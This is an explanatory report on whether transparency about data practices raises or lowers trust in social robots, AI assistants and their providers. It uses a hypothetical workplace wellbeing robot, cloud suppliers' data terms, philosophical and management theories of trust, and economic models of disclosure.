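# How Transparency About Data Use Affects Trust in Robots, AI Systems and Their Providers

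## What robots record, who receives it, and what trust means

Social robots and AI assistants work by recording the people who use them. A robot that holds a conversation needs a microphone and usually a camera, and it often passes part of what it picks up to outside companies whose software turns speech into text or writes the robot's reply. Data transparency means telling users about this: what personal data the machine collects, why, where the data sits, for how long, who sees it and how they use it. At a workshop in Cambridge on robots that coach people in mental wellbeing, one participant questioned whether a user can really trust a robot "if how their data is used is unclear", as Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) report in *Who Owns the Robot?*

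It is less clear how users would react if someone did explain the data use. They might trust the robot more, or they might learn something off-putting, and either reaction might affect their view of the company behind the robot but hardly affect their view of the robot itself. Another participant in the Cambridge workshops asked whether an employer or a health care provider owns the robot. Both would count as providers here. The term means any organisation behind the robot that can access its data or make decisions about that data, whether it is the manufacturer, the supplier of the AI model, or the employer, shop or clinic that deploys the robot.

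### A wellbeing robot at work

Suppose an employer lends its staff a wellbeing robot. Once a week, an employee talks to it about something they enjoyed, are grateful for, or managed to finish. *VITA* (Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes, 2023) describes a robotic coach of this kind, tested for four weeks with 17 people at a tech company, in enough detail to trace data between its components. That was a research project under a university's ethics review, but in this example the employer owns the robot and no researcher is involved.

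The microphone and camera stay on throughout the session, and several programs process the raw sound and video at once. One detects when the employee is speaking. Another tracks small movements of the face, such as a raised inner brow, and a third extracts features of the voice, such as pitch. A fourth turns the facial expression into two numbers, valence (how pleasant the feeling looks) and arousal (how agitated or calm it looks). A fifth detects what the designers call interaction ruptures, moments when the employee seems awkward or reacts to a mistake by the robot. None of this requires interpreting the employee's words, and all of it can run on the robot or on a computer beside it.

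The data that leave the building are the spoken words. VITA sends the employee's speech to a Google service for transcription, then sends the transcript and the earlier part of the conversation to an OpenAI language model that composes the robot's next line. An OpenAI filter screens both sides of the conversation for content such as self-harm. If it flags something the employee has said, the robot ends the session and announces that it will call the researcher. In an office, someone else would have to fill the researcher's role, and the employee would presumably want to know who.

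The reply then goes to Amazon Polly, a service that turns text into speech. Amazon handles only the robot's lines, but it still receives summaries of what the employee has shared, because summarising is one of the robot's three standard responses.

The software also trains a separate model for each employee, which develops from week to week as it learns when to summarise, ask a follow-up question or ask for a new story. After each turn, the model receives a reward equal to the valence of the employee's face, relative to that person's own baseline, plus the length of time they spoke. An employer who deleted every transcript would still hold a model shaped by the employee's face and talkativeness. *Robots as Mental Well-being Coaches* (2022) notes that a robot may be unable to adapt to each person without storing something about them.

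EU law distinguishes between recording an expression and inferring an emotion from it. Under the EU's guidelines, concluding that a person is happy is emotion recognition, but noting that the person is smiling is not (Biometric Update, *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*). The EU's AI Act has prohibited emotion recognition at work since 2 February 2025 (Wolters Kluwer, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). The Act makes an exception for medical and safety purposes, but the European Commission's draft guidelines interpret it narrowly and exclude systems that look for burnout or depression from it (Lewis Silkin, *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices*, 2025). So an employer in the EU probably could not turn on VITA's reading of faces. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers inference from biometric data (Technology's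 Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025), so guessing someone's mood from the words of a transcript would seem to fall outside it.

### What each provider can do with the data

The three outside suppliers, Google Cloud, OpenAI and AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business), publish terms for developers who use their services. The table gives the 2026 terms as they would apply today to a robot with VITA's design.

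| Supplier | What it receives | What it keeps by default | Use for training or improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | The employee's voice | For live audio, only metadata such as the time and size of the request; for audio sent for later transcription, the transcript for about five days | Only if the developer opts in |
| OpenAI | The transcript and the conversation so far | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days in most cases; some features keep conversations until someone deletes them | Only if the developer opts in |
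| AWS | The text of the robot's replies | Content that Amazon may store to improve the service, possibly in another region | Yes, unless the customer opts out |

The defaults differ, but in every row the choice belongs to the account holder, who is the developer or the employer, and the employee has no setting to change. A developer who joins the programme in Google Cloud's *Data logging* pays less for transcription and in exchange lets Google train its products on the recordings, which a limited set of Google's staff and contractors can access. Under its strictest option, OpenAI keeps no prompts or replies after processing a request. This option is open to "eligible API customers", according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and requires the company's approval. (An API is the channel through which a developer's software calls the model.) When a customer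 opts out at Amazon, the company also deletes the copies it had stored for service improvement, according to AWS's *AI services opt-out policies*.

Where data is processed or stored also depends on the provider and the customer's settings. Google processes speech globally unless the developer selects an EU or US endpoint. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose the region where it stores the content of their conversations, but this commitment doesn't cover account data or usage statistics.

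Google's page is a decent model of data transparency. It explains what the company stores, where, for how long, and who else might handle it. But it is written for developers, and the person talking to the robot will probably never see it. The AWS terms make the customer responsible for giving end users a privacy notice and obtaining any consent the law requires. The robot's developer or the employer therefore has to inform the employee.

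The suppliers' terms also don't settle what those two keep for themselves. The developer may store transcripts and the personal models on its own servers. The robot may send diagnostic data to the hardware manufacturer. The employer may have access because it owns the account or because it can ask for the data. Even without hearing a recording, a manager could learn a good deal from a list of who booked sessions or an average mood score for a team of four.

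### Trust and its grounds

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper from management research, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. The last condition makes the definition apt for data, because the employee cannot watch what happens to the audio once it has reached a server.

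Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation, predictability and confidence, all of which can occur around an office robot. An employee who uses the robot because a manager expects it is cooperating, which does not require trust. A provider that sold every transcript would be perfectly predictable, but nobody would want to be vulnerable to it. An employee who has no idea that the audio leaves the room is not trusting Google with it. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Mayer and colleagues call this state confidence, and reserve trust for cases in which someone recognises a risk and accepts it. This distinction makes the effect of data transparency harder to measure, because the employee may have nothing to trust or distrust until they are told about the cloud service. Trust scores from before and after they are told may measure slightly different things.

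Trust is also different from the risky act itself. An employee may be willing to tell the robot about a bad week but never do it, or may tell it reluctantly because the session has ten minutes left.

Mayer and colleagues name three grounds on which people judge another party worth trusting.

Ability is competence in the relevant area. For the workplace robot's developer, it includes knowing that Amazon's opt-out exists and setting it correctly. If a well-meaning developer misses the setting, Amazon can store the robot's summaries of what employees said.

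Benevolence is the trusted party's wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. In the 1995 article's example, an employee considers telling a manager about mistakes and shortcomings, but a manager with little attachment to the employee may use the information to help the company at the employee's expense. A transcript stored by a robot raises the same worry.

Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. An employer shows integrity if it promises not to read transcripts and keeps that promise even when it has to choose whom to lay off. An employer that announced it would read every transcript, and did, would be keeping its word, but few employees would credit it with integrity. Honest transparency about data use can therefore lower trust if what it reveals is bad enough.

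The three grounds can vary separately, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. People also differ in how readily they trust others they know nothing about.

All of this concerns perception, whereas trustworthiness here refers to the qualities that make trust deserved, whether or not anyone gives it. A careless employer with a friendly robot may be trusted more than a scrupulous employer. Trust is warranted when it matches how the trusted party behaves. The 1995 definition also requires that the other party be identifiable and that the truster see it as acting with a will of its own. An employer easily meets this condition, but a robot may not.

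### What a complete disclosure contains

Researchers use "transparency" in more than one sense. Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025), in *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, apply it to what personal data a system collects, why, and how it will use or share the data. In research on robot behavior, it often means showing what the robot is doing at the moment. Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Should robots display what they hear?*, study a Pepper robot whose chest tablet shows a transcript of what it has just heard. This display is useful for catching errors, but it doesn't show where else the transcript goes.

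Explainability means telling users why a system made a decision or took an action. If the employee wants to know why the robot asked a follow-up question, an explanation would be that its model had learned to favour actions that keep people talking and looking pleased. Explainability can overlap with transparency about data use, as this explanation also reveals that the camera reads faces, but it leaves out who stores the readings.

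Nilgar and colleagues use "disclosure" for a robot passing a user's information on to someone else, and other researchers use it for users talking about themselves. In this report, it always means a statement by the provider or the robot about data practices. "Data sharing" means the user giving information to the machine.

A complete disclosure for the workplace robot would answer these questions:

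- What does the robot collect? The answer should include what software derives, such as valence scores, as well as sound and video.
- Why? Coaching is one purpose, and improving Amazon's speech products is another.
- Where does the data sit: on the robot, on the employer's servers, or in a cloud region abroad?
- For how long? Audio, transcripts, abuse logs and the personal model each need their own answer.
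- Who can see it? This means named companies, their contractors, and the employee's own manager if that is the case.
- What can the employee refuse or delete, and does the coaching continue if they do?

The last question is about user control, which means the user's power to approve, refuse or limit uses of their data, or to delete the data. A provider can describe its practices fully without offering this control, and it can also answer every question falsely.

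### The kinds of evidence

Theory comes first because it must establish whether trust can apply to a machine at all, and why unclear data use should matter to someone it hasn't harmed. Interviews and workshops then record people's worries in their own words, including worries researchers hadn't thought to ask about, but they can't establish how common those worries are. Surveys reach more people and can include separate questions about the device and the company. They show which attitudes occur together, but usually not whether one causes the other.

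Experiments can identify causes because the researcher decides who receives which disclosure. Many are vignette studies, in which people read about or watch a situation and rate it without living through it. Nobody's own data is at stake in a vignette, which is a serious limitation when trust is defined in terms of vulnerability. Actual behavior needs separate attention because of the privacy paradox, the gap between the privacy concerns people state and the data they go on to share.

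Audits of providers' disclosures assess trustworthiness more than trust. They compare what a provider says with what it does or what the law requires, so a provider can fail an audit even when its users are satisfied. Cases in which hidden data use was exposed come closest to a test with real stakes, because the people affected had already shared their data. However, these cases have no comparison group, and the ones that become public are probably the worst.

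## Whether people can trust a machine or only its provider

When an employee confides in an office wellbeing robot, companies receive what the employee says. Researchers disagree about whether the employee can trust the robot itself or only the companies. Some hold that trust only makes sense towards people and the organisations they run. Others point to experiments in which people treated computers much as they treat each other. Matthias Söllner and colleagues, who study information systems, propose studying trust in the machine and trust in its provider separately.

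The debate over whether people can trust a machine is partly about what "trust" means. Philosophers usually separate trust from reliance, and *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) describes it as widely accepted that trust is reliance plus some extra factor. People can rely on a machine such as a lift, but philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is and whether a robot could supply it.

### People trust people

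*Trust Online* (Friedman, Kahn and Howe, 2000) starts from the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust. On this account, people who trust someone accept that the person could harm them out of ill will or a lack of good will, but don't expect it to happen. Someone deciding whether to trust therefore has to judge how bad the harm could be, how much good will the other party has, and which harms the other party isn't answerable for. For example, engineers haven't betrayed anyone's trust if a house collapses in an earthquake too strong for any building standard.

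Friedman and colleagues write that "people trust people, not technology." They conclude that trust exists only between parties that can feel and extend good will, feel vulnerable and experience betrayal. Those states depend on consciousness and agency, which they judged no machine yet had.

They anticipate the objection that people readily talk about trusting their brakes. Their practical reply is that if a remote server fails and someone loses time or privacy, calling this a breach of trust leads people to look for a moral remedy when the server needed repair. This works well enough for a broken microphone on the workplace robot, but less well when a developer overlooks Amazon's opt-out. Nobody showed ill will, and the fault is in a sense technical, but the employee has a fair complaint against a person who should have known better. Ability, which Mayer and colleagues treat as a ground for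 trust, fits this case better than an account built on good will.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different definition. For Bryson, trust is a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without being certain what the other will do. Software is not a human's peer, so "AI is not a thing to be trusted". Bryson adds that nobody should need to trust it, because engineers can build systems that log who did what and why, and the humans behind the system can then answer for any damage. An access log showing that no manager had opened the transcripts would be more useful to the employee than a robot's reassurance. But the employee would still have to trust people to keep the log honestly and let the employee or an auditor see it.

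The philosopher Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that AI is "something we can have a reliance on" but not something we can trust. It opposes EU guidelines that ask for trust in AI technology itself as well as in the organisations behind it. Ryan compares three accounts of trust, all of which require confidence that the other party will do something, a belief that it is competent, and vulnerability to what it does. The rational account adds nothing further and treats trust as a prediction. The affective account also requires the trusted party to act out of good will towards the truster. The normative account requires it to recognise a commitment and to be a proper target of blame if it breaks that commitment. AI can satisfy the rational account, but Ryan thinks that account describes mere reliance because it ignores motive.

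Ryan distinguishes trust from reliance mainly by whether people feel betrayed when they are let down. People are disappointed when a lift is out of order or the dog tears up the couch, but they feel betrayed when a friend gives away a secret. Ryan also borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats women on the staff well only for fear of legal sanctions. The women can rely on this employer without trusting him. Employees are in much the same position if their company leaves the robot's transcripts alone only because the law forbids reading them. So trust and reliance don't correspond neatly to companies and machines, since people may merely rely on a company too.

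Ryan may even concede too much to machines. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) points out that in Russell Hardin's theory, trust requires more than prediction. The truster must also believe that the other party has the right motives and that its interests include the truster's own. A machine without interests would not meet this requirement either.

Some philosophers do not make good will a condition of trust. *Contextual Trust* (2023) draws on C. Thi Nguyen's idea that trust is an unquestioning attitude. It counts voice assistants and other devices among the things people trust, because people's ties to them can go far beyond mere reliance. By this standard, an employee trusts the robot once they stop questioning it. This fits some of daily life with a device, but it suits data use poorly, because an employee who never learned that audio leaves the room also asks no questions, and Mayer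 and colleagues would not call that trust.

### Computers as social actors

The communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues ran a programme of experiments, "Computers Are Social Actors", to test whether people apply to computers the social rules they follow with each other. *Same Same But Different* (Söllner, 2020) recounts one of these experiments, in which people took a tutoring session on a computer and then rated it. They gave kinder ratings when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on another computer or on paper, much as students give kinder feedback when a lecturer asks for it face to face.

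Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, review a series of these experiments and conclude that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers", including gender stereotypes. The experimenters did not conclude that anyone mistook the computer for a person. If politeness comes from applying social rules this way, willingness to confide might too. An employee may know that the robot has no feelings and still find it easier to open up after it has nodded along for three weeks, whether or not it deserves to be confided in.

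The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh speaks of "quasi trust" in machines that appear to be social others. In reply, Ryan accepts that people can say they trust a machine, but calls this misplaced trust, which can mislead them about what the machine is and obscure the company's responsibility. Ryan and Nass can both be correct, because Ryan is judging whether people are right to trust machines, while Nass is describing how they behave.

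Ordinary use of the word "trust" does not settle whether people can trust a machine or only its provider. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), a study of how Africans understand trust, asked respondents what trust meant to them, without specifying trust in AI. Some answers covered "human or machine", while 29 mentioned only humans. Many used both words that suit a system and moral words such as honesty and respect. However, the rest of the questionnaire was about AI, which may have led respondents to think of machines.

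The social-actors research has also had mixed results since the 1990s. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) lists failures to reproduce the effects, and a suggestion that the effects occur with new technologies and fade as people come to understand the technology. In the paper's own experiment, people watched videos of either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, with voices at four levels of humanness. They then filled in two trust questionnaires, one designed for humans (covering competence, benevolence and integrity) and one designed for technology (covering functionality, helpfulness and reliability). Scores on the two did not differ significantly. Body and voice each changed how humanlike the machine seemed, but neither significantly affected trust.

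This counts against the expectation that a friendlier body or voice raises trust by itself, although watching a video is very different from confiding in a robot. The similar scores are harder to interpret. People will rate a loudspeaker's benevolence if asked to on a questionnaire, but their ratings don't necessarily mean they think the loudspeaker wishes them well.

### Two trustees

Söllner and colleagues argue in *Understanding Trust in IT Artifacts* (2013) that trust is a suitable concept for people's relations with technology, but that researchers who study trust in a system should also study trust in its provider.

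The trustor gives trust and the trustee receives it. In Söllner's account, a trustor needs consciousness and agency to weigh up harm and good will. A machine cannot make these judgements, so it can never be a trustor. Söllner thinks it can still be a trustee, and that Friedman and colleagues were wrong to rule out both roles.

Friedman and colleagues require both parties to be able to extend good will, especially the trustee, so a machine without good will can be neither truster nor trustee. Söllner and colleagues can treat a machine as a trustee only by dropping this requirement, which in effect they do. They argue that benevolence presupposes a choice to be benevolent or not, which software following a predefined logic doesn't have. Söllner also cites a brain study in which deciding whether to trust a human activated different regions from deciding whether to trust a humanlike avatar.

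The theory therefore bases trust in a system on the system's own performance, helpfulness and predictability. Performance is the user's perception that the system helps them reach their goals. The workplace robot performs well if it transcribes speech correctly and asks questions that fit what the employee has said. Helpfulness is the user's sense that the system adapts to them and provides support when needed. Predictability means the user can roughly foresee what the system will do, even without understanding how it works. For example, an employee might know that the robot will always ask for a good memory and then ask a follow-up question.

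Söllner bases trust in the provider on Mayer and colleagues' grounds of ability, benevolence and integrity. Although these resemble the grounds for trusting the machine, a high rating on one set is weak evidence of a high rating on the other. For example, a robot can be perfectly predictable for years even if the employer using it has no integrity.

Helpfulness is the weakest part of this scheme. Söllner explains it partly as the user's feeling that the system's main goal is to support them. But the designers of VITA, the robotic coach described earlier, reward its personal model when the employee looks pleased and keeps talking. An employee could easily experience the result as devoted support. Yet the designers chose the goal, and whether it serves the employee depends on the designers' good will, which the theory had assigned to the provider.

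It is also unclear whether data handling affects trust in the machine or trust in its provider. It seems to be the provider's responsibility, but *Understanding the Formation of Trust in IT Artifacts* (Söllner, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2012) found in a laboratory experiment that indicators related to user data were especially important in forming trust in the system itself. This makes some sense, because a robot that recognises speech on its own processor does not need to send an employee's voice to Google, and that is a fact about the robot as well as the company that built it.

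Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, make a similar division, in which users rely on the technology itself and trust its supplier. They call this the duality of trust and use it to answer the objection that people can only rely on technology, not trust it. They also distinguish types of trust by what each rests on, such as feeling, calculation or formal procedures, and use these types to help explain why people use technology from companies they distrust. Someone may dislike a company's values but judge from experience that its product works, or have faith in the regulations it must follow. They may also have no choice, for instance if their job requires the product.

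### Who can promise confidentiality

Suppose the robot runs for a year without a fault, hears every word correctly, adapts to each employee and never does anything unexpected, while the provider sells the transcripts. The robot would earn top ratings for performance, helpfulness and predictability, and nothing in a session would warn the employee about the sales. Ryan makes the same distinction between machine and provider with eBay, where users rely on the website to function but trust the company to make sure nobody scams them.

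On this point the people-only view seems right, and the reason has little to do with consciousness. This matters because the view's premise about what machines lack may not hold for future systems. Friedman and colleagues wrote "not yet", and Ryan's argument covers only narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. Developers now disagree. *Honesty and Its Limits* contrasts Askell and colleagues' proposal, which treats Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as a proper target of trust, with Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", whose safety case rests on preventing agency.

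Even if the language model inside the robot wished the employee well, it could not control the employer's account settings, how long a supplier keeps its logs, or who can open the transcripts. It could discourage the employee from naming a colleague, and perhaps warn that others may read the conversation, but its promise to keep a secret would be only as reliable as the provider's.

Confidentiality depends on who controls the data. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) bases an ethical theory on the control that developers keep over an assistant's persona, memory and engagement settings while users come to depend on it. It proposes judging developers by fiduciary standards, like those that require a lawyer to act in a client's interest. In an office, control is divided. The developer may have written the robot's character, but the employer decides whether a manager gets a login,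 so a duty on developers alone would not cover the person the employee is most worried about.

Duenser and Douglas argue that transparency reduces the need to trust a developer because it shows how a system actually operates, whereas an explanation is only a representation that the user has to believe. By that standard, most data transparency is closer to explanation. If the company states that it deletes audio after 30 days, the employee cannot watch the deletion happen. The employee can learn from such a statement what they would be trusting the provider to do, but they need some trust in the provider to believe it.

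### From the robot's manner to its provider

People can't easily follow advice to judge the provider, because they never meet it. The employee deals instead with a robot that has a gentle voice and remembers last week's story. The robot's manner may determine how the employee feels about the whole arrangement, including the provider, which they have had no chance to assess.

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people who behave socially towards a computer are actually thinking of its programmer. All participants in their first study had an identical interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with the programmers. The two groups responded differently, which they should not have done if people normally think of a computer's makers when using it.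 A second study, which replaced the programmer with a different imagined human, had a consistent result. Sundar and Nass conclude that people respond to the computer itself as the source.

Carli and Najjar (2021), in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, think it is pointless to tell people not to trust robots. They argue that trust is an emotional response that comes before reasoning, and that designers of social robots deliberately add humanlike features to encourage it. They worry about manipulation and want designers to aim for the minimum trust a robot needs to work. They also describe the view that trust in a machine is "translated trust", which comes from trusting the expert behind it. The worry about the office robot goes in the opposite direction, from the machine to the people behind it.

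Friedman and colleagues deny that people can trust an online environment itself, but they accept that people read cues in it to judge the good will of others. They complain that designers choose misleading cues, such as the padlock icon in the Netscape browser, which suggested a kind of security quite unlike that of a real padlock. A robot that leans in and lowers its voice when someone mentions a divorce would give a far stronger cue, and it might do so whatever its provider's data policy.

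A robot's considerate manner gives the employee some evidence that the provider is skilled, and perhaps thoughtful, if the provider developed the robot. It is almost no evidence about an employer that bought the robot from a catalogue.

This argument overlooks the possibility that people respond to the machine without thinking about anyone behind it, and so form no opinion of the company. The employee would then share a great deal without trusting the employer or Google. Another employee might like the robot and conclude that the employer must be decent. Data transparency would make the first employee aware of parties they had not considered, whereas it might correct the second employee's impression of the employer.

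Research on assistants has not been organised to separate trust in the machine from trust in its provider. *Trust in Smart Personal Assistants* (Zierau, Engel and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 papers and grouped them by whether they traced trust to the assistant's interface, its interaction with the user or the explanations it gave. None of these groups is about the provider.

### What a study could check

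The people-only view is partly a claim about what trust is, and no survey could refute that part. If employees said they trusted the robot, Ryan would reply that they were relying on it or that their trust was misplaced. But the view suggests where people should direct blame and feelings of betrayal once they know the facts. The other positions are easier to turn into hypotheses. Suppose researchers let people use a robot for several weeks, changed one thing, and asked separately about the robot and the provider. The table shows what the researchers would expect to find under each position.

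| What changes | People trust only people | Computers as social actors | Two trustees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot starts mishearing people | Disappointment, but no sense of betrayal unless someone was careless | People judge the robot much as they would an inattentive person | Trust in the robot falls, and trust in the provider falls less |
| Users learn that the provider sold transcripts | They feel betrayed by the provider and blame it, not the robot | Some also feel let down by the robot they confided in | Trust in the provider falls sharply, and trust in the robot falls less |
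| The robot becomes warmer | It matters only as a cue to someone's good will | Trust in the robot rises | Trust in the robot rises more than trust in the provider |

The worry about the robot's manner adds a prediction to the last row, which is that a warm manner should also raise trust in the provider, most of all among people who know nothing about the provider. Researchers could test this by telling half of these people beforehand that the company storing the recordings had no part in designing the robot. If people take the robot's warmth as a sign of the provider's good will, this information should weaken the effect of warmth on trust in the provider.

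Söllner hypothesises more specifically that trust in the system matters most for whether people use it, and trust in the provider for whether they stay loyal, for example by recommending the provider or trying its other products. The two kinds of trust should also have partly different causes. Letting users customise a system should mainly raise trust in the system, and good communication from the provider should mainly raise trust in the provider. Söllner tested these hypotheses with 234 students at a university that was introducing a new information system.

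Data transparency is communication from the provider. If Söllner's reasoning extends to it, a clear account of where transcripts go should change what employees think of the employer and the developer more than what they think of the robot, and a study that asked only about the robot could miss most of the effect. The 2012 laboratory result is evidence against this, since participants counted the handling of their data as part of what made the system itself trustworthy.

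## Why unclear data practices should lower trust

An employee who knows that a robot sends transcripts to its provider, but not what the provider does with them, still has to decide how much to tell the robot. Suppose the employee thinks the provider is equally likely to delete the transcripts after each session, keep them, or sell them. Employees who knew the facts would rate their trust in the provider at 90, 50 or 10 out of 100, respectively. These numbers are arbitrary, but they help show what a provider should expect to lose by leaving people uninformed.

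When planning their study of a coaching robot, Nilgar and colleagues hypothesized that users who don't know how a robot uses their information might suspect hidden surveillance or assume the worst. This hypothesis combines several reasons for distrust. People may dislike risks they cannot judge, draw conclusions from a provider's silence, fear that their data will leave the setting where they gave it, or doubt the provider's motives.

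### Odds that nobody can judge

Economists distinguish risk, where people know the odds, from ambiguity, where they don't. The standard illustration comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 described two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. When people can win a prize by drawing a particular colour, many prefer the first urn whichever colour wins. No estimate of the second urn's contents can justify both choices. Someone who prefers the first urn for red should think the second holds fewer than 50 red balls, and someone who prefers it for black should think the second holds fewer than 50 black balls, but the second urn holds 100 balls in total. These people seem to dislike the ambiguity itself.

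An employee who knew that exactly a third of providers sold transcripts would face a known risk, and could reasonably rate an unknown provider at 50, the average of the three ratings. Few employees have a figure like that. An employee without one might think the chance of a sale is anywhere from zero to two thirds, with the other two kinds of provider sharing the rest equally. The average rating is then 70 if the chance is zero and 30 if it is two thirds. In one common model of ambiguity aversion, people judge an option by the worst odds they consider possible, so this employee would rate the provider at 30. Learning that the chance of a sale is one in three, though not good news, would by itself raise the rating to 50.

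Ambiguity can only put off people who realise they are taking a gamble, so it won't deter an employee who has never heard of the cloud service. People may also dislike ambiguity less when they have nothing clearer to compare it with. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky reported in 1995 that people valued an ambiguous bet less than a clear one when they considered both, but that the difference shrank or disappeared when each person considered only one. Most offices with a wellbeing robot presumably have only one model, and its users may never see a robot with clearer data practices. A study that shows each participant one robot with clear data practices and one with unclear practices might therefore find a stronger dislike of unclear data use than employees feel at work.

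### The unravelling argument

A provider knows its own data practices and chooses whether to reveal them, whereas the contents of an urn are a matter of chance. Two economics papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), show what a buyer should conclude when a seller knows how good a product is but doesn't say.

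Grossman imagines a seller of boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller says a box holds at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" and shows that the seller's best response to it is to disclose everything.

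The same reasoning applies to the three providers. If none of them discloses its practice, employees can only give each the average rating of 50. The provider that deletes transcripts can raise its rating to 90 by saying so, so it does. Employees then know that a silent provider either keeps transcripts or sells them, so they rate silent providers at 30. The provider that keeps transcripts can now raise its rating to 50 by disclosing that, so it does too. Only the provider that sells transcripts is still silent, and employees rate it at 10.

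| Providers still silent | Rating of a silent provider | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| All three | (90 + 50 + 10) / 3 = 50 | The one that deletes, which gets 90 |
| The ones that keep and sell | (50 + 10) / 2 = 30 | The one that keeps, which gets 50 |
| The one that sells | 10 | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. The steps do not have to happen one after another, because an employee who follows the reasoning can rate a silent provider at 10 on the first day.

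Milgrom's proof is shorter and works for any number of providers. Every provider can get its true rating by disclosing, so none will accept less. If employees' beliefs are correct on average, the ratings they give must have the same average as the true ratings, which is 50 here. Since no provider is rated below its true rating, none can be rated above it either, so no provider benefits from hiding anything.

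The result holds even in the case Grossman was mainly interested in, where a monopolist sells to customers who have no experience of the product and won't be back. That is when a seller has the most reason to mislead them. Silence still hurts the seller because these customers can refuse to buy. An office seems similar in that employees can't choose among competing robots, but if the employer makes the sessions compulsory, a rating of 10 may do the employer very little harm.

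### Why silence often goes unpunished

Both papers assume that sellers cannot get away with false statements. Grossman limits the argument to claims anyone can check for free, such as the weight of a diamond, and contrasts them with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. "We delete your transcripts after every session" is as precise as a diamond's weight, but an employee can't check it. If all three providers can safely say it, all three will, and it will leave employees where they started, at 50.

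When a quality is hard to check, Grossman's remedy is for the seller to offer a warranty against something easy to observe. Buyers can't inspect how well a manufacturer has built a car, but they notice when it breaks down, so they should be suspicious of a seller who won't fully guarantee the car. A provider could likewise promise to compensate employees if it ever sold their transcripts, but an employee may never find out about a sale.

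Users must also notice when a provider is holding something back. Milgrom's model assumes, in effect, that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." An employee who does not know that a robot can build a personal model from facial expressions will not notice that a privacy notice omits this. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller can then do best by reporting the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. A provider with space for three facts on the robot's screen might choose encryption, the deletion of audio and a ban on advertising. Milgrom's buyer would be wary about everything else, but many real users would probably be reassured.

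In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested how sceptical people are when others can withhold information. One player held private information and could pass it on to a receiver, who then had to act. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. How much the informed players withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average.

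In the example, suppose that employees still rate silent providers at 40 after the best provider has disclosed its practices, when 30 would be correct. The provider that keeps transcripts will disclose, because 50 is better than 40, but the seller will stay silent and get 40 when it deserves 10. If employees rate silent providers at 55, the provider that keeps transcripts has no reason to disclose either. The accurate expectations in the experiment suggest that providers may be good at judging how much silence their users will tolerate. Repeated feedback might teach users to be more suspicious, but office employees get little of it, because they don't usually learn what a silent provider did with their words unless someone exposes it.

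Milgrom mentions another possible outcome, in which the buyer ignores every report and the seller therefore makes only uninformative ones. Neither can do better by changing course alone. Milgrom sets this outcome aside as unnatural, since a buyer would hardly ignore precise information, but something similar seems to happen with privacy notices. According to Nissenbaum's *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), there is ample evidence that people neither read privacy policies nor understand them when they do. A provider that expects nobody to read its notice has little reason to make it informative, and users who expect this have little reason to open it.

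Finally, unravelling requires users to agree on which practices are better. Everyone prefers more apples, but some employees would rather have a robot that remembers last month's conversation than one that deletes it. If users disagree about which practice is worst, those who "assume the worst" will assume different things.

### Data outside the setting where someone shared it

The unravelling argument takes the ratings as given, so it doesn't explain why employees would give a rating of 10 to a provider that sells transcripts. The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a reason. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that people's privacy is secure when others gather and pass on information about them in ways that suit the setting and follow its norms.

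These norms specify who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it may be shared, which Nissenbaum calls "transmission principles". In the 2011 article's example, patients expect a doctor to keep their medical information confidential and accept that a specialist may need to see it, but they would be shocked to learn that the doctor had sold it to a marketing company. The two cases differ only in who receives the information and on what terms.

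In a coaching session, the employee sends information mostly about themselves, though some of it may be about a colleague who has agreed to nothing. The recipients are the robot and whoever is needed to run it, and the implied terms are that the conversation is confidential and used for coaching. If a manager reads the transcript while deciding whom to lay off, this breaks the norm even if the manager learns nothing embarrassing. If the provider tells the employee only that it "may share data with partners", the employee doesn't know who will receive the information or on what terms, and so can't tell whether anyone is breaking the norm.

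This explains what people would object to if they knew about it, but not what they assume when they don't know. Patients mostly assume that their doctor respects the norm, and employees might assume the same of a robot that behaves like a counsellor. In that case, an unclear practice would not lower their trust until the facts came out.

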